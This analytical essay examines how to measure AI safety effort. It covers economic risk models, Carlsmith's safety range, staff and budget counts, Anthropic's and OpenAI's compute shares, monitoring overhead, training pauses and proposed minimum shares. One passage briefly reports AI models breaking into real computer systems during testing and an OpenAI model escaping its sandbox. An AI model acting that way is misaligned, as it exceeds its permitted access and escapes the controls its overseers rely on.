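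A later paper also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) models the cost of safety as consumption that society gives up. If technology allows people to consume an amount $T$ and they keep a fraction $x$ of it, hazard is proportional to $T^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$. With the simulation's values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, holding hazard constant means giving up 29 percent of possible consumption after one doubling of technology, 50 percent after two, and 65 percent after three. Consumption still rises 41 percent with each doubling, but the share given up for safety has to keep growing. If it stayed at 29 percent, hazard would rise again as technology advanced.

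Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster growth can make long-run survival more likely, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and become rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In their simulation, people have about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely from today, and jumping ten years ahead adds about 0.7 percentage points. In the revised version (2025), they conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually positive and may be high.

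The main result assumes that all technologies speed up together, which is the important condition for AI. In an example in the 2024 version, dangerous technology accelerates while safety tools improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival drops to zero. If AI capability speeds up and methods for controlling it do not, AI looks more like this example than like the main result.

Both versions also depend on someone weighing costs and benefits for everyone. In comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, readers discuss the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that a country afraid of conquest may spend heavily on war and dangerous technology however rich it becomes. Wealth would then not bring the shift towards safety that the growth models predict. AI companies that fear being overtaken are in a similar position.

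In another model, which Jones (2016) compares to Russian roulette, developing new technology is dangerous but having it is safe. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account, every proportional advance carries the same risk, however fast it happens and however advanced the technology already is. If capability doubles once a year, hazard per year stays constant without any increase in the safety share. If capability starts doubling three times a year, hazard per year triples, although each doubling is as risky as before. On this view, safety effort should be compared with how fast capability grows, and a pause in development would remove the danger.

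### Carlsmith's safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes the problem as a gap between a developer's capability frontier, the most capable AI it can build, and its safety range, the span of capability it can handle safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range, but people may lose control of the AI if the frontier moves outside it. Carlsmith introduces this framework in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* and develops it in the next essay, *AI for AI safety*.

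The quantity to watch is therefore the difference between the top of the safety range and the frontier. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the range reaches 120 and the frontier is at 100. Later the range reaches 240 and the frontier is at 210. The margin has grown from 20 to 30, although the ratio has fallen from 1.20 to 1.14. If the range had reached only 200 by then, the developer would be in danger, even with a far bigger safety budget than before. Either measure shows whether the frontier has left the range, but the difference can rise while the ratio falls, so they can give opposite results on whether a safe developer is getting safer.

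Both quantities in Carlsmith's picture are levels of capability, not safety effort. Effort matters because it extends the range, but a developer could spend more on safety every year without extending the range if the money went to the wrong problems, or could extend it a long way with one good idea. Carlsmith uses "safety progress" to mean the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, and treats judging risk accurately and holding back capability when necessary as equally important.

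Carlsmith expects AI to do much of the work in both capability and safety research. Stronger models speed up capability research, and they can also speed up safety research. If safety research gains much less from this help, he expects the frontier to leave the range quickly, unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold capability back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report a more hopeful argument from its supporters. Stronger models give safety researchers better systems to study as well as better assistants, so progress in capability advances safety research too. If that is right, an hour of safety work may achieve more as capability grows, and the effort needed to keep hazard constant would grow more slowly than $\alpha/\beta$ implies.

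A critic on the Alignment Forum, where Carlsmith posted the essay, called the safety range "a little more dubious" than the capability frontier. A company that did everything right may be able to safely deploy far more capable systems than it can with real managers and real mistakes. Carlsmith accepts that his picture leaves out a good deal, including that capability has many dimensions and that risk comes in degrees. Leaving out degrees of risk matters when the picture is used to judge a company, because the hazard formula has no line between safe and unsafe, and a developer just inside the range may be only slightly safer than one just outside it.

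### Work that lasts and work that has to be repeated

A single exponent also obscures the difference between safety work that can be shared and safety work that must be repeated. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example from biology, monitoring wastewater for new diseases helps protect people from every risky experiment under way and costs the same whether there are two or twenty, but safety equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. AI safety has both kinds of work. If researchers find a training method that stops models from cheating on tests, the developer can reuse it on the next model. But testers have to start again with each new model, and monitors have to check what every agent does.

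Suppose a developer needs 50 people to research safety methods, 10 to test new models and 10 to monitor agents. The need for testing doubles every three years as releases become more frequent, and the need for monitoring doubles every year as more people use agents. The need for research stays the same.

| People needed | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on methods | 50 | 50 | 50 |
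| Testing new models | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Monitoring agents | 10 | 80 | 640 |
| Total | 70 | 150 | 730 |

The total grows about 29 percent a year in the first three years and about 70 percent a year in the next three. Each kind of work grows at a constant rate, but the fastest-growing kind makes up an increasing share of the total, which raises the overall growth rate. An analyst who estimated the need for safety work from the first three years would badly underestimate the next three.

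Software does much of the monitoring, as at Anthropic, where people review only the high-priority cases. The number of reviewers could therefore grow far more slowly than the number of agents. The computing power needed for monitoring would still grow as agents were used more, unless each check required less of it.

Research may not stay at 50 people either, because existing methods can fail on stronger models and have to be replaced. Suppose researchers find ten useful methods a year and half of all existing methods stop working each year. The stock of working methods will level off at 20, where the developer loses ten a year and gains ten. A developer that needs 40 would have to double its research and keep it doubled. If methods never stopped working, the original team would reach 40 in four years.

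New ideas also tend to get harder to find. Aschenbrenner assumes this is true of both safety technology and ordinary technology, citing evidence that research productivity has fallen across many industries. In his model, safety technology can improve forever only if the number of people working on it keeps growing. For research on safety technology, a count of the methods that still work, like Gan's stock of safety knowledge, is a better measure than the yearly budget. Last year's spending on testing and monitoring, by contrast, does not help with this year's models.

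### When capability makes systems safer

$\alpha$ could also be negative, in which case more capable systems would need less safety effort. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a negative safety tax. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people will buy unless it drives both well and safely. A company that improves such a car to sell more of them will also make it safer.

Some test results seem to suggest that AI systems become safer as they become more capable. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) rose with general capability. One explanation is that more capable models really are safer, since they make fewer mistakes and better understand what people want. Another is that some of these benchmarks mostly test general ability, for example by asking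 questions that take knowledge to answer truthfully. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could then present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

To tell whether safety effort has helped, an evaluator has to compare a model with others of similar capability. Suppose a model scores 90 on a safety benchmark and its predecessor scored 80. If models as capable as the new one typically score 89, extra safety work accounts for about one of the ten points. The same problem affects the exponents in Jensen and colleagues' model. They assume that safety grows as a power of safety compute, partly because scores on some safety benchmarks grow that way with compute. If those benchmarks partly measure capability, they are weaker evidence for this assumption than they seem.

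Other harms require skill, so they appear or get worse as models improve. A model that cannot hack will not break into a company's network, however badly it behaves. The Claude models that got into real computer systems during testing had the skill to do so, as did the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox. A weaker model in the same environment might have tried the same things and failed, causing less harm despite behaving about as badly. The employees who told Axios that some unreleased models were both more capable and harder to control described a worse case, in which behavior deteriorated as capability increased.

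The incidents are hard to reconcile with the idea that greater capability is enough to make a system safe. However, this evidence does not come from a controlled comparison, which would put weak and strong models in the same situations, with the same safeguards, and count what went wrong. The self-driving car example also depends on customers noticing the danger. A business that buys a coding agent will notice if the agent deletes its files, but it has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger attack someone else's network.

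A more capable model can do more harm even if it fails less often, because each failure can do more damage. Suppose a weak agent fails in 5 of every 100 tasks, and each failure takes an hour to repair. A stronger agent fails in only 1 of every 100, but it has access to more systems and acts faster, so each failure takes 100 hours to repair. Per 100 tasks, the stronger agent causes 100 hours of repairs and the weak one causes 5, even though the stronger agent would appear five times as safe on a benchmark that only counted failures.

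## Safety staff and money: totals and shares

AI developers rarely disclose how many people do safety work or what it costs, so most figures come from outsiders who counted names on websites. Figures for developers' overall spending have become easier to find, because Anthropic's October 2026 filing includes its accounts.

### Counting the people

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many people work on AI safety, first in 2022 and then in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He measures in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

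| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

For the newer count, he listed 67 active organizations that do technical work and 49 that do nontechnical work. He looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn employees and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people work on safety. The largest technical entries are the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do, with 31. Many of the others are research groups led by a single professor or start-ups with three or four employees.

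This method misses people who do safety work at organizations that do not specialize in it. It would not count a university researcher who spends half her time on alignment and half on improving models' scores. When a reader was surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and that occasional contributors could make the real total much larger.

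The growth rates in the table are also less reliable than the totals. McAleese found more organizations the second time, including some that had existed for years, so part of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from better searching. A reader noticed that McAleese had raised his estimate for 2016 from under 50 technical researchers to over 100, and guessed from the pattern of revisions that the current figure is still 50 to 100 percent too low.

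McAleese also fitted a curve to the years from 2010 to 2025, which gives a slower growth rate of 21 percent a year for technical staff. This rate understates growth, because he assumed that each organization had always had its present number of safety staff. He counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, for example, the year it was founded. All the growth in the curve therefore comes from new organizations rather than from hiring at existing ones. He accepted that this made his figure for 2015 too high.

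Another commenter estimated that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If it grows 35 percent a year, the middle of that range, the ratio of safety to capability researchers falls by 28 percent in three years if safety staff grow 21 percent a year, and rises by about 12 percent if they grow 40 percent a year. Both rates for safety staff come from the same author's data, so whether the field is falling behind depends on which one is used.

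Glass.ai's count for Parmy Olson's March 2026 column in Mint covers only four companies but defines safety work more broadly. The 373 people it counts include those who keep AI tools in line with human values, secure them, or try to stop them from sending users into psychosis. Anthropic employs 119 of the 373, about three times McAleese's count of 40.

These two counts should not be joined into one series, because they define safety staff differently. McAleese's lists have about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including governance staff. Replacing those with Glass.ai's 373, which also covers xAI, would raise the worldwide total from 1,100 to roughly 1,370. The field would seem to have grown by a quarter in about six months, when only the definition and the set of companies had changed.

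Safety shares are also unreliable when the staff counts come from different dates. Mowshowitz found a headcount of about 5,300 in Anthropic's filing, as of September 30, 2026. Dividing Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff by that number gives a share of 2.2 percent, but the 119 dates from March, and Anthropic has since moved staff into safety work. With another 100 safety workers, the share would be about 4 percent. Neither figure is reliable enough to show a trend, though both are low for a company that presents itself as more careful than its competitors.

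A small share of a company's staff can produce important work. Olson mentions that at DeepMind, which employed about 4,000 people, a core team of about a dozen did most of the research on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize. One person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. Olson offers these examples as signs that companies win a lot of praise for small investments, which may be true. They also show that headcount is a poor guide to results, especially in research, where one good idea can matter more than fifty extra people. Headcount is a better guide for work such as reviewing alarms, where each person can handle a limited number of cases a day.

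### Government and charitable budgets

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a budget of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $10 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the British budget is more than eight times as large, though the British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one. As a share of national income, Britain therefore spends more than sixty times as much on its institute.

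These budgets also offer a rough check on McAleese's staff figures. He lists 75 people at the British institute, or £880,000 of budget per person. Government researchers cost far less than that, so either much of the money goes on computing, grants and outside contractors, or he has counted too few people, or, probably, both.

Charitable foundations pay for much of the safety research done outside companies. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders in the field, offered about $40 million in grants for technical safety research over the following five months. That is a large sum for nonprofits, but the whole field costs $330 million a year if each of the 1,100 workers McAleese counts costs $300,000 a year, including overheads.

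AI developers spend far more. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to a chart from R&D World, more than Merck, Pfizer or Johnson & Johnson. That is about $54 million a day. The British institute's annual budget would cover a day and a half of that spending, and the American center's would cover about four and a half hours.

Governments don't need to match these sums, because an institute that checks a finished model doesn't have to pay for building it. But the gap limits what governments can do, because an institute with $10 million can't hire many people whom a developer would pay $1 million a year.

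### Which spending to divide by

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it spends on safety, but a crude estimate shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Applying the 6% safety share that Anthropic reported for one week in July gives $356 million. Paying 119 safety staff an assumed $1 million a year each would add about $60 million for the six months, for a total of roughly $415 million.

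The company's total operating costs were about $17 billion in the same six months, judging by the revenue and operating loss in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The last row of the table below is based on the capital spending, mostly on data centers and chips, that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. After their first-quarter results, they together planned to spend about $725 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The table uses half of the 2026 figure to match the six-month period.

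| Denominator | First half of 2026 | Growth in a year | Safety share, if safety cost $415 million | Change in the ratio, if safety spending tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $9.74 billion | about 5 times | 4.3% | down 40% |
| All operating costs | $17.0 billion | 5.1 times | 2.4% | down 42% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times | 4.6% | down 22% |
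| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times | 17% | up 29% |
| Capital spending, four largest firms | $362 billion | 1.8 times | 0.11% | up 70% |

Safety spending is 4.3 percent of research spending and about 0.1 percent of the four firms' capital spending. A critic could make safety spending look smallest by comparing it with capital spending, but that comparison is the least useful for showing a decline because capital spending grew most slowly. If Anthropic had tripled its safety spending over the year, the ratio of that spending to the four firms' capital spending would have risen by 70 percent, while its ratio to Anthropic's own research budget would have fallen by 40 percent.

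Capital spending is the worst of these denominators for judging how a developer treats safety. Most of the capacity it pays for will serve customers, many of whom use it for things other than frontier AI. It also buys equipment that lasts for years, whereas a salary pays for one year's work. A $10 billion data center that lasts five years costs about $2 billion a year. Adding capital spending to developers' costs also counts some chips twice. Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon by 2036, so the same chips can appear as capital spending in Amazon's accounts and as research costs in Anthropic's.

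Total operating cost, like total headcount, rises when a company expands its sales. Anthropic's sales and marketing costs rose sixteenfold in a year, partly because it pays a share of the revenue to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

Research spending is the fairest basis for a claim about priorities, because safety and capability teams compete for it directly. However, Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool for all its work and does not disclose how it splits their cost in its accounts. Its research figure also includes some internal use of Claude, such as employees writing ordinary software, which has little to do with building stronger models.

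Other companies reveal less. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, based on audited statements that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Anthropic's operating expenses that year were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). If each company had spent $400 million on safety in 2025, safety would have made up 3.2 percent of total costs at Anthropic and 1.2 percent at OpenAI.

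Long contracts now commit Anthropic to much of the future growth in its compute spending. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, nearly six times its current annual rate. To keep safety spending at 4.6 percent of compute spending, as in the table, Anthropic would have to raise it from $830 million a year to about $4.8 billion. Anthropic can't easily cancel most of the compute, but it has signed no comparable contract to expand safety work.

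### Why the safety budget is hard to find

Even a company that wanted to publish its safety budget would have to decide how to count work that serves both safety and capability. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on safety alone, $300 million on work that serves both, and $1.6 billion on capability alone. The same spending gives a safety share of 5 percent if the lab counts none of the shared work as safety, 12.5 percent if it counts half, and 20 percent if it counts all of it.

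Reorganizations create a different problem for counting staff, because outsiders often notice a team only when it has a name. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, promised it computing power, and dissolved it within a year. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI also dissolved its preparedness team in August 2026 and reassigned the staff, who had assessed whether new models could cause catastrophic harm.

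Suppose a company breaks up a safety team of 40, and 25 members continue the same work inside product teams while 15 move to other jobs. A count of named teams would show a loss of 40 people, but the number doing safety work has fallen by only 15. Even if all 40 continued the same work, they might still lose influence, because a separate team has a leader who can argue for delaying a release, while people scattered among product teams report to managers who want to ship. Staff numbers don't capture this influence, so an outsider who wants to know what a reorganization changed would do better to ask who now signs off on the risk assessment.

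When pay rises, safety spending grows faster than safety staff. If a lab raises its safety budget from $50 million to $90 million while average pay climbs from $500,000 to $750,000, the number of safety researchers it can employ rises from 100 to 120. The budget has grown by 80 percent and the team by 20 percent. If the lab's total research budget also grows by 80 percent, safety's share of the money stays the same, and that share doesn't show that most of the increase went to higher salaries.

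Changes in pay and computing prices can also distort comparisons between safety and capability work. Computing gets cheaper while researchers get more expensive, so a dollar buys relatively more of whichever kind of work relies more on computing. If that is capability research, a constant safety share of spending buys a shrinking share of the work.

### When every lab improves and the industry gets worse

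All the shares so far are for a single company or a whole field. The trend for an industry can be the opposite of the trend at its companies, because the industry's share is an average in which companies with bigger budgets count for more. The example below uses two labs, with budgets in an arbitrary unit of money.

| | Budget before | Safety before | Budget after | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
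| Lab A | 10 | 1.0 (10%) | 12 | 1.44 (12%) |
| Lab B | 10 | 0.1 (1%) | 100 | 2.0 (2%) |
| Both | 20 | 1.1 (5.5%) | 112 | 3.44 (3.1%) |

Lab A raises its safety share and so does Lab B. Total safety spending more than triples. Yet the combined share falls from 5.5 percent to 3.1 percent, because Lab B, which cares less about safety, has gone from half of all spending to nearly nine-tenths. In symbols, the combined share is

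$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is each lab's safety share and $w_i$ is its portion of total spending. Here both values of $s_i$ rise, but the weights shift towards the lower one.

If each lab had kept half of the spending, the combined share would have risen to 7 percent, the average of 12 and 2. The labs' own improvements therefore added 1.5 points, and the shift in spending towards Lab B took away 3.9.

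This complicates the dispute over competition. Lab B's manager can say that the company doubled its safety share, and an industry spokesman can say that no lab cut back. A critic can reply that the industry now does less safety work per dollar of AI research. The critic is right, but would be wrong to accuse either lab of lowering its standards.

Competition could still lower the share of the industry's spending that goes to safety, even if no company becomes less careful. If customers and investors favor labs that spend little on safety, those labs grow faster and pull down the average. A regulator who watched only individual companies would miss this. Conversely, if the more careful labs grow fastest, the industry's share can rise even if every lab cuts its own a little.

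Anyone comparing two years of industry data should check which companies each year includes. A survey that adds xAI or Meta in its second year could show a lower average safety share solely because of that addition.

### The proposal for a third

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They wanted this funding to be comparable to spending on capabilities.

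If every lab meets a minimum share of a third, so does the industry as a whole, however the labs' relative sizes change. Both labs in the table would have met a rule that only required each lab to raise its share from the previous year, even though their combined share fell.

No frontier developer appears to be near the target. A third of Anthropic's research budget for the first half of 2026 would be about $3.2 billion, nearly eight times the rough estimate of $415 million. Counting dual-purpose work more generously would close some of the gap, but closing all of it would require another $2.8 billion of such work in six months. Staffing also appears to fall well short. Even if only half of the 11,000 or so employees at the four labs in Olson's column work on research, a third of that research staff would be more than 1,800 people, about five times Glass.ai's count.

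Many nonprofits easily exceed the one-third target because they work only on safety. One of them is Bengio's own organization, LawZero, which McAleese lists with ten people. The target is therefore harder to meet for the companies whose models matter most than for small specialists.

A large developer might struggle to spend that much well. For Anthropic, a third of research spending at its current rate is about $6.5 billion a year. If computing took the same share of that money as it does of the rest of the research budget, roughly $2.5 billion would be left for staff and other costs. At $1 million per person, that would pay for 2,500 people, four times the number of technical safety researchers McAleese found worldwide. Supporters of the target can answer that the company could reassign its capable engineers, as it has begun to do. But a sudden jump to a third would probably put many people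 on problems they knew little about, and the first year's results might disappoint.

The proposal also counts work on ethical use, which could include bias, privacy and misinformation, so a company might reach a third without doing much to stop a model from escaping human control. A company measured on its percentage also has a reason to relabel other work as safety. A binding target would need a rule for shared projects and an auditor to check that companies followed it.

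### Comparing countries

Comparing countries raises the same difficulties, along with the question of who funds the work. The only Chinese entry on McAleese's technical list is a ten-person research group at Peking University. His other list includes four Chinese organizations with a total of 35 people. Together, the Chinese groups on both lists make up about 4 percent of the worldwide total.

The figure almost certainly undercounts Chinese safety work. McAleese's method finds organizations that are devoted to safety and say so publicly, often in English. Foundations support dozens of such nonprofits in the United States and Britain. China has little independent funding of this kind, and its researchers tend to work in universities, state institutes and companies, where their work would not show up as a separate organization.

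So the 4 percent is better evidence about independence than about total effort. Independence matters separately because a researcher whose salary comes from a developer or a government may find it harder to publish bad news about them. If China tripled its safety budget through state laboratories, spending would rise, but the number of people free to criticize might not. Costs also differ by country. If a researcher costs a third as much in Beijing as in San Francisco, the same budget pays for three times as many people there.

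Economists have long dealt with a similar problem in comparing armies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in 2024 Ukraine spent 34 percent of its national income on its military, the highest share in the world, or about $65 billion. The United States spent 3.4 percent, or $997 billion. Ukraine's share shows how much its people were giving up for defense, but the dollar amounts are a better guide to how many missiles and aircraft each country could buy.

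A safety share is likewise useful as evidence of priority. Lab A, which spends 12 percent of its budget on safety, gives up more for it than Lab B, which spends 2 percent. But Lab B spends more in total, 2.0 to Lab A's 1.44, so it can run experiments that Lab A can't afford. The share might be a reasonable guide to which lab to trust with a difficult decision, but the amount is a better guide to which is more likely to make a discovery that needs a big budget.

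A country's military can also grow stronger while its share of national income falls. The United States spent around 9 percent of its national income on defense in 1960. The share is smaller today, but the economy has grown so much that the country spends far more after inflation. Whether it is safer depends on what its rivals have done since then. Ukraine devoted an extraordinary share of its income to defense in 2024 but still spent far less than Russia, which spent an estimated $149 billion.

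## Compute for safety, including work done by AI systems

Outsiders have to estimate safety staff and budgets from websites and company accounts. Compute should be easier to measure, because it comes from a countable stock of expensive machines that can log every job they run. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Compute figures also include the research that AI systems now do, which payroll figures leave out.

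### Anthropic's sample week

In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* That share excludes compute used to serve customers. Judging by the accounts in its October filing, Anthropic devoted about 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year to uses other than serving paying customers. If the July week was typical, safety research got about 4.4 percent of all Anthropic's compute.

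Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called its figures conservative because of its rule for work shared evenly between safety and capability. Someone still has to decide which projects are evenly shared. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 4 go to work that helps only safety, 2 to work that mainly helps safety, 8 to work that helps both equally, and 86 to capability. Anthropic's rule would presumably give a safety share of 6 percent. Counting the evenly shared work as safety would give 14 percent. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that counts compute with any positive effect on capability as capability compute, which would give 4 percent.

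Press accounts disagree about what Anthropic's second published figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni, writing for Reuters, took it to be safety's share of the compute in research carried out by AI itself, as did Business Today and Mint. Ghaffary, at Bloomberg, wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives 12 percent as the share of research compute used by all AI-driven research, whether or not it concerned safety.

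On Soni's reading, safety makes up twice as large a share of AI-driven research as it does of Anthropic's research overall. AI-driven research also cannot use more than half of all research compute, since 12 percent of half is already the full 6 percent used for safety. On the EconoTimes reading, the safety share of AI-driven research cannot be determined and could be anything from none to half.

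Some evidence supports each reading. Soni and Business Today call both figures "conservative", which makes more sense if both are safety shares. But EconoTimes adds that Anthropic discussed two ways of pacing development, reserving compute for safety and limiting the compute available to AI research agents. A company weighing those options would want to measure the two quantities that EconoTimes describes. The disagreement is unresolved, and only the 6 percent figure is safe to use.

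### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent is about three times Anthropic's 6 percent, but it applied to a fixed stock of compute. If compute grows by a factor of $r$ each year, the pledged amount equals $20\%/r^t$ of the stock after $t$ years.

| Years after the pledge | Compute doubles yearly | Compute triples yearly | Compute quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
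| 1 | 10% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Share of all compute over the four years | 3.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Tripling each year matches the growth of OpenAI's data center capacity from 2023 to 2025, and quadrupling is the rate in Gan's takeoff scenario. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year before, so its compute was growing faster than the world's. If its compute tripled every year, OpenAI would have needed to give alignment 81 times the original amount by the fourth year to keep alignment's share at 20 percent.

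The table also assumes, generously, that a fifth of the 2023 chips would be used for alignment throughout the four years. "Over four years" could instead mean that OpenAI would spread one year's use of those chips across the four years, which would cut the bottom row to a quarter of the values shown, or about 0.3 percent at the tripling rate. But "secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, in which case the promise covered more than a fifth of the chips it was running in 2023.

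OpenAI apparently delivered far less than the 20 percent it had pledged. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team never came close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI then dissolved the team with about three years of the pledge left. Other alignment researchers at the company may have received some of the compute afterwards, but confirming this would require figures from OpenAI.

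Promising a fixed amount of compute has advantages. Researchers can plan around it, and it doesn't shrink if the company has a bad year. But most people who hear "20 percent" will think it means a fifth of whatever compute the company has at the time.

### Monitoring and pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI used the same 20 percent figure for a different quantity, the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this overhead applies only to the work that the system covers, which is the riskiest. If the system covers a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring takes up about 2 percent of the new total. If it covers half, monitoring takes up 9 percent. If it covered everything, the figure would be 17 percent rather than 20, because the monitoring itself adds to the total.

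Unlike the pledge, this 20 percent keeps pace with growth. If the riskiest work triples, so does the monitoring, without anyone having to approve a bigger budget.

But the overhead is a poor measure of how well the monitoring works. If engineers make the monitor twice as efficient, the overhead drops to 10 percent and effort measured in compute halves, although the system still checks every action. If managers instead narrow their definition of risky work, the overhead stays at 20 percent while fewer actions get checked. To interpret the figure, an outsider would also need to know how much of the company's work the system covers.

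At about the same time, OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and the developer rewards the results it wants.) A pause like this raises safety's share of compute even if nobody does extra safety work. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 for safety and 94 for capability, and the pause idles 30 of the 94. Safety still gets 6 units, but the lab is using only 70, so the share rises to 8.6 percent. When training restarts, the share returns to 6 percent.

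Two such weeks of pause raise the annual share only from 6.00 to 6.07 percent. But a lab that sampled a single week during the pause could report a share almost 50 percent higher than usual. Dean and Larsen's scheme would prevent this because it lists idle chips as a separate use, so they stay in the total and the share remains 6 percent throughout.

In OpenAI's case, part of any rise would have come from actual safety work. The company said it used the two weeks to harden its research systems and red-team them (have people attack them to find weaknesses). Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the measures, and in the meantime it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. A pause can also help without any new safety work, by giving existing research more time to catch up before the next model arrives.

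### Who gives up the compute

OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, which settles who pays for it. The monitoring still needs chips, and Gan's paper is mainly about which source of chips is better.

Gan calls the reference split "full speed". It gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. By the end of the 18 months, 5 percent of the lab's compute equals 40 percent of what it started with, so the lab could announce an eightfold increase in safety compute without having raised safety's share.

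Raising the share is harder. To go from 5 to 10 percent, the lab has to take five points from either capability research or customers. Taking them from capability research cuts its share from 50 to 45 percent. In the baseline, capability advances with the square root of research compute, so it advances about 5 percent more slowly. Taking them from customers cuts their share from 45 to 40 percent. Gan also values customer services by the square root of the compute they receive, so customers lose about 6 percent of that value.

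Taking compute for safety from capability research delays each new capability, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for it, while taking it from customers leaves those dates unchanged. Gan divides the danger into two parts. "State risk" builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use, because there are repeated chances for someone to misuse it or for the model to act against its developers' intentions. "Step risk" comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. Slower research adds state risk by prolonging the time spent at each level, but it does not change step risk.

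Slower research also makes customers wait longer for the end of the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs compute for capability research. In Gan's baseline, how much customers lose from this delay determines where the compute for safety should come from. If all the freed chips can serve customers, their share of compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent when the period ends, so they lose a lot from delay and do better to give up some compute now. If none can, their share stays at 45 percent, they lose little from delay, and capability research should give up compute as well. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period.

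The answer changes for a lab that already spends most of its compute on research. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, cutting it is the cheaper option even if customers could use every freed chip. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts attribute at least 73 percent of compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that such a lab should fund extra safety work from capability research. That 73 percent includes safety research and internal use, so the capability share must be somewhat lower, but it would have to be nine points lower to reverse the conclusion.

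Under the plan that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise get during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Gan also runs the same plan assuming that full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and the plan cuts that to 14 percent.

The two results are more alike than they look. The chance of catastrophe $P$ depends on the total hazard $H$ that builds up over the period:

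$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

The plan lowers a 75 percent chance to 51 percent, which cuts the total hazard from 1.39 to 0.71. It lowers a 25 percent chance to 14 percent, which cuts the total hazard from 0.29 to 0.15. Because the plan removes about half of the danger in both cases, the result depends less on how dangerous Gan assumes AI to be than on how strongly safety knowledge is assumed to reduce the danger. That assumption comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, and no experiment has measured the effect.

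### Minimum shares and how to check them

The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum compute shares for customers and for "transparent safety research", along with restrictions on the model that a lab may use for research and a monthly limit on risk. Together, the two minimum shares limit the compute available for everything else. If a lab must give at least 50 percent of its compute to customers and 15 percent to safety, capability research can have no more than 35 percent.

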